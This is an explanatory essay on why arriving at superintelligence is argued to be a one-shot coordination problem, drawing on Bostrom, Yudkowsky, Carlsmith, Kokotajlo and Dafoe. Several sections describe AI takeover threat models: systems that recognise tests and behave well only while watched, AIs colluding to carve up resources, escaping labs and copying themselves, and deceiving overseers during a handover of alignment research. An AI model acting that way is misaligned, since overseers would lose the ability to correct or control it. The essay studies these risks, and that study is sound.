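# Why the transition to superintelligence is judged to be a high-stakes, one-shot challenge for coordination

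## The claim and its four parts

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field of thought. Many writers on advanced AI believe humanity has to get the arrival of superintelligence right the first time. They also believe that this requires rival firms and states to act together, and that development will not pause while they work out how. Critics dispute each part of this judgement.

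The most common definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a mind that far outdoes human beings at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, stresses that these domains include persuasion and manipulation as well as science. Some writers reserve the term for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

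The usual account of how AI could get that far is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains in a review of Bostrom's book on the subject:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of the next improvement. While human researchers supply the effort, it grows only as fast as their numbers and budgets. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of the effort, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If that effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance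 also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on its length.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend. This is difficult partly because a system can satisfy the words of a goal but defeat its purpose. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, disagrees with Bostrom about the danger but repeats his example of a system with the goal "make us smile", which could paralyse people's facial muscles into permanent grins.

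A misaligned system is far more dangerous if it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one party or set of AI systems to take over the world if it tried. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how some experts expect a state to gain this advantage. In their scenario, a small lead in automated AI research would widen until no competitor could close it. The leader would then use its AI for cyberattacks, drone swarms and missile defences that leave its rivals unable to retaliate.

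These writers most fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as "endurable" rather than existential, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

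As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence. The strongest AI systems are agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect.

### Why rivals might fail to act together

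A coordination problem is a situation in which each party, choosing alone, helps produce a result that all would prefer to avoid. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between being careful and rushing. According to Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, rushing would involve less safety research, less willingness to accept delays while engineers install and test control methods, and less use of methods that need extra computing power or reduce performance. In the invented numbers below, higher is better, and only their order matters for the dilemma.

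| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A does better by rushing in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both rush and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had been careful. Both rushing is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

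A promise to be careful does not help by itself, since each developer still gains one point by breaking it. An enforced agreement can remove that gain. Suppose inspectors catch a rushing developer with probability *q* and impose a loss of *L*. Rushing then yields an expected 4 − *qL* points against a careful rival and 2 − *qL* against a rushing one, so being careful is better in both cases once *qL* is greater than 1. Weaker inspection therefore requires heavier penalties, and no penalty is large enough without inspection.

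The dilemma also depends on the payoff of 4 for rushing alone. A developer that rushes may cause a disaster that destroys it too. If fear of this lowers the payoff below 3, each developer does best to be careful as long as it expects the other to be careful. There are then two equilibria, a good one in which both are careful and a bad one in which both rush, and the rivals need mutual confidence more than enforcement. One of the main disputes is over which of these games real developers and governments are playing.

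### Four premises

The full judgement rests on four premises, and a reader can accept or deny them one by one.

1. Stakes: the outcome could be as bad as an existential catastrophe, or extraordinarily good.
2. Finality: nobody could undo the worst failure, so nobody could learn from it and try again.
3. Joint action: a good outcome needs many actors to act together, including actors who compete.
4. Timing: development will not stop until those actors are able to do so.

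The problem would be milder without any one of the four parts. Without the stakes premise, superintelligence would resemble the choice of a railway gauge, which many parties must agree on and which is expensive to reverse, but which threatens nobody's survival. Without finality, it would resemble the thinning of the ozone layer, one of Bostrom's examples of a global harm that humanity can endure. That harm is serious and shared, but it can be corrected after the damage appears. Without the need for joint action, it would resemble the first atomic bomb test. Some people were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a failure that would have been both total and final, but a single project could check the physics and decide. Without the timing premise, humanity would still have a hard problem, but could put off the dangerous step until it was ready.

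Because the conclusion needs all four premises, it is less certain than any of them. If each had a probability of 80% and they were independent, the probability that all four are true would be about 41% (0.8⁴). They aren't independent, since a fast takeoff would make the premises about finality and timing more likely to be true. A low probability would not settle what to do. Bostrom argues that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small.

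Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine reject the stakes premise. They expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, but not to cause extinction or let one country overpower all the rest. Many also expect slower progress, which would weaken the timing premise too. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who gave a technical reason for doubt in 2015: research might hit a wall of "exponentially growing complexities" that limits machines and human brains alike. Bengio has since changed his view considerably. Amadori and colleagues cite his later estimate, made with 95% confidence, that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away.

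People who expect societies to adapt step by step deny finality, because they think failures will start early and small and institutions will correct them as they occur. The economist Robin Hanson, again in Brundage's review, gives one reason for this view. He argues that intelligence consists of many separate skills which many separate groups improve, so no single project is likely to leave the rest of the world behind. Others point to checkpoints where people could still intervene, such as by refusing an AI system access to weapons or shutting it down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* answers that a superintelligence could hack its way to the weapons and would prepare for the shutdown in advance. That answer works only against checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. It does not address the correction of weaker systems before then, which is the strongest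 part of the step-by-step view.

Two groups reject joint action for different reasons. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine accept that the stakes are extreme and progress is rapid, but believe that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. They therefore think the right country or alliance must build it first, and that agreement with rivals can come later, on the winner's terms. Critics of a worldwide agreement argue that it would do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent.

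Agar rejects joint restraint for another reason. He grants that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of wiping out humanity, but he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce one, and he accuses Bostrom of conflating the two claims. Agar argues that the ability to act in the world comes in degrees and that machines will acquire it gradually. He therefore expects the research that creates the control problem to solve it too, and thinks any delay would postpone the solution. His example of a knowledgeable but "clumsy" agent was Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not have planned a trip to any of the cities it named. AI agents have since closed much of this gap between knowledge and the ability to act, while alignment methods remain imperfect. This doesn't refute his expectation of a solution, but it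 leaves less time to find one.

A more practical objection to the timing premise is that governments have restrained some dangerous technologies before, and rivals sometimes hold back when a danger threatens them both. Assessing this objection requires historical evidence, not definitions.

People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine come closest to accepting all four premises. They roughly agree with the dominance camp about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they think humanity is not on track to keep control of it.

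### Where the judgement came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one better than people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so such a machine would design better machines, which would design better ones again. The first would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Quotations often leave out this condition, but Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good wrongly expected such a machine before the year 2000, according to a passage reproduced in *Technological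 Singularity*.

He later reversed himself on the larger point. In an autobiographical note of 1998, which the New Statesman (2023) quotes, Good wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. The remark covers stakes, joint action and timing, though he offered it as a suspicion, not a worked-out argument.

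Bostrom made the argument for finality in 2002. People learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, he wrote, but with an existential risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Somebody has to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it first occurs. He added that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everybody whether or not they paid for it, so markets may supply less of it than people want. Foresight may not be enough either, since he observed that people had predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway. Bostrom's long list of risks placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways humanity might die out, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in.

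Twelve years later, Bostrom devoted a book to the claim, *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote in the preface that "it also looks like we will only get one chance", since an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The hedge is deliberate, and the same preface warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who set out to find an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, before anyone knows how to tame an owl. Two or three stay behind to study taming, but they have no owl to practise on and fear that the others will return with an egg before they have finished. In an interview for the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016), however, Bostrom said that it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed superintelligence.

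### What would make superintelligence unusual for policy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and ask what that would change for governments and other powerful actors. They look for circumstances that should shift almost anybody's priorities in the same direction, whatever they were to begin with, and don't defend a moral theory or a political programme. They find thirteen such circumstances, group them under four headings, and derive twelve aims from them.

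| Heading | Unusual circumstances | Aims for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous technological gains; risk of destruction by AI; catastrophic failures of global coordination; turbulence | Prompt progress towards safe superintelligence; workable safety techniques; means to stabilise the world if coordination fails; order during the change |
| Allocation | Risk to people who never agreed to it; upheaval in wealth and power; uncertainty about who will win; vast riches | Benefits for everybody; a small share of resources for widely held values; continuity |
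| Population | Digital minds that may have interests; very fast growth in their numbers | No mistreatment of digital minds; coordinated choices about creating new ones |
| Process | Novel and technical questions; fast events; old norms that may no longer serve | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptable rules |

Their case for universal benefit starts from a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears her share of the risk whether or not she consents, so fairness requires that she also receive a share of the gains. The gains could be large enough to make such sharing cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of world output would pay every person $40,000 a year.

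Most people value each extra dollar less as they grow richer, and nobody knows in advance who will build superintelligence first. Most actors would therefore benefit from agreeing beforehand to share the proceeds, much as people benefit from buying insurance. Such an agreement would change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by narrowing the gap between winning and losing the race, which would reduce the reward for rushing. It would do less to discourage rushing by a government that fears conquest by the winner more than it wants the money.

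Bostrom and colleagues propose a more drastic answer to catastrophic coordination failure. A superintelligence might discover a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity, and containing it could take surveillance and restraint on a scale that no government has attempted. They therefore want some actor to have the option of stabilising the world by force of authority if nothing else will avert disaster. They mention intensive global surveillance and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Either would give a few people immense power, and they also list the concentration of power among the dangers of the transition.

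Faster progress is also one of their aims, partly because people alive today might otherwise die before they could benefit from the medicine that superintelligence makes possible. But they observe that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to create, while the decisive events of the transition could happen much faster. They see two ways to close that gap: build the capacity to make and impose global decisions far more quickly than treaty negotiations allow, or slow AI development until ordinary negotiations can keep up.

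## The argument that there is only one try

Bostrom stated the finality premise briefly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have made it central to their case against building superintelligence. They regard alignment as a one-shot problem, meaning that the worst failure would leave no chance to try again.

Their argument starts from how developers get AI systems to behave today. Nobody writes a modern system's aims into it line by line. Developers train a system, find out where it misbehaves and train it again, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes current methods as a cycle of failing, learning and retrying. That works as long as everybody survives the failures. The argument that it will stop working has four steps:

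1. Developers can safely test alignment methods only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone.
2. The methods must later work on systems that are strong enough to do so.
3. Conditions will have changed by then, in ways that can make a tested method fail.
4. If a method fails on such a system, nobody survives to learn from the failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call the two periods "before" and "after". In the "before" period, an AI system can neither kill everyone nor stop people from changing its goals. In the "after" period, an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, so the system must never make one.

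Yudkowsky had made the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. Carlsmith (2024) quotes the passage in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. If people had unlimited retries, Yudkowsky wrote, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anybody runs a system so capable that misalignment would kill everyone. One of his examples was a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He granted that researchers can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems before then.

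The argument depends mostly on the claim that conditions will have changed. Most plainly, a strong system has an option that a weak one lacks. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to trusting somebody with money. Lending a person ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, even if their character never changes, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing.

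A capable AI system may also recognise a test and behave well during it, but not when it matters. In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, calls this a huge difference from almost every other field of engineering. A rocket can't recognise a test, so engineers can replace an astronaut with a dummy of the same weight and trust the result. MIRI adds that many alignment problems don't appear in systems weak enough to be safe. Training a system to avoid dangerous patterns of thought may only make those patterns harder to detect.

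MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively, and the institute has drafted a treaty for such intervention. The estimate depends both on the argument that there is only one try and on MIRI's view that current training methods cannot reliably give an AI system the aims its developers want.

### Three failures from outside AI

Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the argument with two space missions and a war. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio so that they could deal with this general kind of problem. On 11 November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that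 might have repaired the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

Yudkowsky concludes that a radio link doesn't make a distant probe as easy to repair as a car that a mechanic can walk over to, because an error can destroy the link itself. In AI, the counterpart to the radio link is a plan to retrain a misaligned system or shut it down. Viking lost the use of its antenna by accident, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to disable such controls.

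Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in September 1992, shows how good engineering can fail in new conditions. It fell silent after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had vacuum chambers for testing, experience from earlier probes, and full knowledge of the physical laws that governed the fuel, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in space. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are in a much worse position because they understand the inner workings of their systems far less well than NASA understood its fuel lines.

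His third example is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross it, which would give the French time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, with aircraft protecting them from French bombers, and France fell. France had learned a great deal from the First World War, but it couldn't go back to 1929 and extend the line. He uses the example to illustrate ruin, in which the loser of such a war can't apply what it learned from the defeat.

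Commenters corrected some of the history. One of them, drawing on the military historian Bret Devereaux, wrote that France built the Maginot Line to push the German attack into Belgium, where the French army would meet it in a single decisive battle. The plan worked until the battle, which France lost. The commenter didn't think this undermined the argument. Another commenter raised the more serious objection that the German plan was also a first try, and it succeeded. One side usually wins a war, even though each may get only one chance.

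Three failures chosen as illustrations cannot show how often first tries fail. In the same discussion, a former aerospace engineer gave a rough figure for early cubesats, very small satellites often built by university teams. About half of those launched up to 2009 never made contact with the ground or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer attributed most of this improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to beginners who bought parts that had already flown. On this account, the rate fell largely because a smaller share of launches were first tries.

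### Gradual change, rival AIs and small errors

Yudkowsky argues that small steps don't guarantee enough time to learn, in reply to people who expect a slow takeoff to leave room for correction. He compares this to the German army crossing the Ardennes one battalion at a time. France could not see the first battalion, work out what was wrong with its defences and rebuild them before the next one arrived.

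This reply shows that gradual change may not be enough, but not that it never helps. One commenter observed that forts take years to build, while an invasion takes days. If a takeoff lasted years, governments might have time to ban the training of more capable systems during it. The small steps would also have to show how dangerous larger ones would be. Another commenter imagined someone who fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, and then one with two tenths, gives little reassurance unless the tester knows how the danger changes with size.

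Another hope is that several superintelligences would keep one another in check, so that the rest would stop any one that turned on humanity. Yudkowsky argues that this plan still gets only one try, because everyone dies if it fails. He also expects it to fail, because superintelligences could negotiate detailed bargains with each other and could gain more by dividing up the Earth's resources than by protecting humans for the sake of an orderly society. His prediction of failure assumes that nobody has aligned any of them.

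Harmless errors do not remove the problem either. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it cannot keep trying once it runs out of money. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a project as a whole is recoverable because many mistakes within it are. People will survive most mistakes with AI, but a severe enough one would leave no chance to try again.

Yudkowsky denies having said that researchers must solve alignment by pure theory, without learning from existing systems. He does think that a sensible engineer would refuse to build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Serious engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, he writes, because they accept only projects that should work according to well-understood science. An aerospace engineer, for example, would refuse to design a contagious virus that stops ageing, however careful the procedures,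 because nobody knows what a working design would look like.

### When an unrepeatable step is dangerous

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, thinks the phrase "first critical try" can mislead. He argues that a step nobody can repeat deserves alarm only if there is a reasonable chance that it will fail. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because poison would leave no chance to learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. In the same way, a small experiment near a supervolcano is not alarming just because an eruption would be final.

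People also sometimes succeed at hard technical tasks on the first attempt, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. Engineers generally manage this by working first on lower-stakes tasks that are similar enough to the real one, until they have good reason for confidence. This approach failed with Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Like the engineers behind the moon landing, the bomb's designers relied on what they had learned from smaller steps, but they were wrong about how far it applied.

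Carlsmith then asks whether a critical try has to happen. He ties it to the first moment when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, because from then on human survival depends on what those systems choose to do rather than on what they can do. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Kind of advantage | What could disempower humanity | What disaster requires | How avoidable it is |
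|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting without help from others | That agent tries to take over | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents that are able to work together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid, because people will probably use some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Agents that seek power separately within a short period | All of them make that choice in the same period, with or without contact | Harder still, because cutting off contact between agents doesn't prevent it |
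| Long-term correlation | Agents that seek power separately over a long period | All of them make that choice at some point in the period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have longer to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith believes people should try to prevent any single AI system from ever being able to take over the world. They could do so by spreading power widely and steadily improving defences. An intelligence explosion would make this difficult, since one system might copy and improve itself faster than everybody else could respond.

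Using AI to restrain AI can create a new danger. People may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, or another AI system to supervise an assistant whose work they cannot follow. As more of the world's power passes through such systems, they could together defeat humanity even if none could do so alone. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about relying on rival AIs, though with less certainty. Carlsmith lists several ways to avoid or delay the danger. People could give some of the defensive work to AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own, or to ordinary tools whose properties humans can check. They could also deny AI agents private channels for planning together. He thinks these measures would become difficult to maintain against highly superintelligent agents, and he expects that some group of AI agents will eventually be able to defeat humanity collectively if development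 continues unabated.

Several AI systems could rebel at around the same time without conspiring. One might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across server farms in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may be unable to contain both if the escapes happen within a few days of each other, but if they happen six months apart, people may regain control after the first before the second starts. A war or natural disaster could also prompt many systems to act at once, because it would improve each one's chance of success. A visible rebellion by one system could persuade others to join.

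Carlsmith's analysis complicates the argument for finality but does not refute it. Because an attempt at takeover has some probability of success, the advantage may arrive gradually, through a series of systems with better and better odds, rather than on a single day. People might not know when they are making a critical try, and if they pass one, a more powerful system may soon present another. But developers and governments may be able to prevent some of these situations, so the number of critical tries depends partly on human choice.

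### How much carries over from weak systems to strong ones

Yudkowsky's essay drew more than a hundred comments, many of them about whether earlier critics had understood him. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had complained years before that Yudkowsky conflated the claim that the first critical try must succeed with the claim that experiments before it can teach nothing about alignment. One defender of the essay compared the critics to someone who, when a painter asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, says the painter is forgetting that sales bring in money. Yudkowsky, his defenders replied, had only ever doubted whether researchers would learn enough.

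Sam Marks, another alignment researcher whose earlier criticism was under discussion, agreed that each level of AI capability brings some probability of an irreversible catastrophe. He thought that work with weaker AI systems could substantially lower that probability. Researchers can study alignment on those systems, use them to strengthen the world's defences, and have them do alignment research themselves. How much this helps depends on how long the weaker systems are available, how well people use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much this work can lower the probability, and that the essay did nothing to settle that question.

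The critics are right on this point. The historical examples show that learning from similar cases can fall short, and the moon landing shows that it can be enough, but neither shows how similar a weak AI system is to a strong one in the ways that matter. Another commenter noted that it is also unknown how often an alignment failure produces a system that deliberately seeks power. If most failures produced AI that was merely careless or cheated on its tasks, people would survive most of them.

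Kokotajlo tried to make the disagreement more precise by treating "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket launch out of the atmosphere was very much a first try, while a new crew's flight to the space station is hardly one if ten identical capsules have already made the trip. He expects at least one critical try with AI to be much more like the rocket launch, partly because developers combine many small changes in each new system and partly because the system may detect that it is no longer in a test.

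He also expects several critical tries during an intelligence explosion, because each generation of AI would help build the next. He would guess the chance of success at about two in three if the only problems were having to succeed once and the usual overoptimism. If two independent tries at those odds both had to succeed, the chance of failure would be about 56%, or 1 − (2/3)².

The quantity that Marks has in mind can enter the same calculation. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first critical try ends in catastrophe, *p*₂ the probability for the second if humanity survives the first, and so on. Then

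chance of surviving *n* tries = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

If the risk stays at 10% on each try, the chance of surviving ten tries is about 35%. If it starts at 10% and halves with each try, the chance of survival never drops below about 81%, no matter how many tries there are. One commenter noted that reducing the risk doesn't help in the long run if it shrinks too slowly. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of survival is one in ten after nine tries and keeps falling towards zero. The outcome depends on how low the risk is at the start and how quickly people, or the AI systems they trust, learn to reduce it. Marks and Kokotajlo both think the series of tries could end if AI systems eventually work out an alignment method that holds for all their successors.

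Many optimists rely on this kind of handover, in which AI systems somewhat better than human researchers solve the rest of the alignment problem. Commenters complained that the essay doesn't address it. Kokotajlo replies in part that the handover is itself a critical try, because systems that can do the research might also be able to deceive the people who rely on it. Developers could make such a step less of a first try by running very realistic tests that the system cannot recognise as tests, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring so that a misaligned system would fail to take control.

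One commenter asked why an AI system wouldn't also face a one-shot problem, since people might shut it down after a failed takeover attempt. Others answered that a system could try again if nobody noticed the first attempt, and that a failed attempt could still kill everyone, for example with an engineered virus. The objection is stronger for early systems, which might be clumsy enough to get caught. But the same commenter worried that a string of feeble attempts by such systems could persuade people that misaligned AI is harmless, and that later systems could learn from those attempts what to avoid.

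### One developer's try becomes everyone's

When Mars Observer failed, NASA lost a probe and everyone else was unaffected. If a developer lost control of a superintelligence, the catastrophe would reach everyone, including people who had never heard of the project, and no rival or government could try again. Extra projects therefore don't provide extra chances. One commenter contrasted this with an asteroid on course for the Earth, which several teams could try to deflect. If three teams each had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88%. If three AI projects had the same odds and any one of them could cause the catastrophe, all three would have to succeed, and the chance of that is about 13%. The first project to succeed might be able to stop the others, but then the outcome would depend on the fastest project, which is unlikely to be the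 most careful.

One developer cannot solve this by being careful. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that building only a weak, safe system achieves little, because somebody else will build a stronger one later. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, has the same limitation. One participant in the discussion of the 2026 essay placed much of their remaining hope in it, because it could expose a dangerous system before it was too late. Another replied that the company would continue anyway, since OpenAI would otherwise catch up.

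Kokotajlo thinks this pressure adds more to the danger than secrecy or poor understanding does. He doubts that a company on the brink of an intelligence explosion would pause development for a year to test its AI more thoroughly, though he thinks it might pause for a month. Largely because of the race, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep to their current plans. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow everyone down.

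His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has run war games in which participants act out the arrival of superhuman AI. In several of them, the AI systems warned chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chief executives overruled them, arguing that China or a rival company would race ahead. A role-playing exercise cannot show what real executives would do, but even a cautious executive who believed the warning could reason the same way. Each executive controls only their own company's launch, and a delay protects nobody unless the other developers wait too.

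## The argument that competition drives development forward before anyone is ready

Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the world as now organised may be unable to hold back a sufficiently dangerous technology of any kind, however careful some developers are.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. If the urn contains a black ball, continued research will eventually draw it out, and people cannot put it back.

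Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is less severe than existential catastrophe, for which Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis.

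The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for a world with three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everybody condemns.
2. Limited global governance. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states believe that their vital security interests are at stake.
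3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom shows how these features combine with a thought experiment that changes one fact about physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

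Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the students and professors it shut out would have speculated about the reason until some guessed it. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and enforced the ban with informants, police raids and executions on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, since law and order might instead have broken down completely.

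### Which kind of danger an AI race resembles

"Easy nukes", as Bostrom calls this scenario, is one of four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors are able to cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first is safe |
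| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
| 0 | People use a technology that seems worthwhile, but it has a hidden and devastating flaw | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to act in ways that would. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take more risk. This can happen even if no developer wants a disaster or thinks one is likely.

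He makes the same point with the first atomic test. Suppose careful calculations had shown a 1% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would have feared that a 1% risk would not stop Hitler, and they might have gone ahead to prevent a Nazi monopoly.

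In a Type-0 disaster, the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated. If every expert wrongly believed that a superintelligence was safe, a single worldwide project would make the same mistake as a group of rivals. Coordination can therefore directly remove only the risks that developers recognise but take anyway because they fear being overtaken. It could still help indirectly with hidden flaws by giving researchers more time to find them.

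Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His examples are either altered history or speculation about future inventions. They help explain why the world might fail to hold back a black ball, but they are not evidence that superintelligence is one. He thinks much stronger policing and global governance could make a vulnerable world safe, though he acknowledges that both could serve a despotic regime.

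### Why people adopt technologies they did not want

Bostrom's account mostly concerns what the world lacks. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has tried to identify what pushes technology forward. His early academic work was on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society in ways nobody chose. A well-known reply to determinists is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe answered in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through" it.

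Competition spreads technology through selection. When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, neighbours that at first ignored the technology must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to the group. Either way the technology spreads, even if everybody would have preferred the world without it. This seldom takes a war, because leaders can see the threat coming. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash.

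His main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to demand that Japan open to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and promised to return the next year with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry, and within decades Japan had become a great power. Japan had made a real choice to give up a technology, but could keep to it only until a stronger country intervened.

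Japan could hold out for so long partly because it is an island, as Dafoe's interviewer pointed out. A state on the open steppe would have had to respond to its neighbours much sooner. The pressure also changes over time. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when competition among states is more intense, because they fear attack or coercion. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but adds that a warning about falling behind an adversary can still move a government to act.

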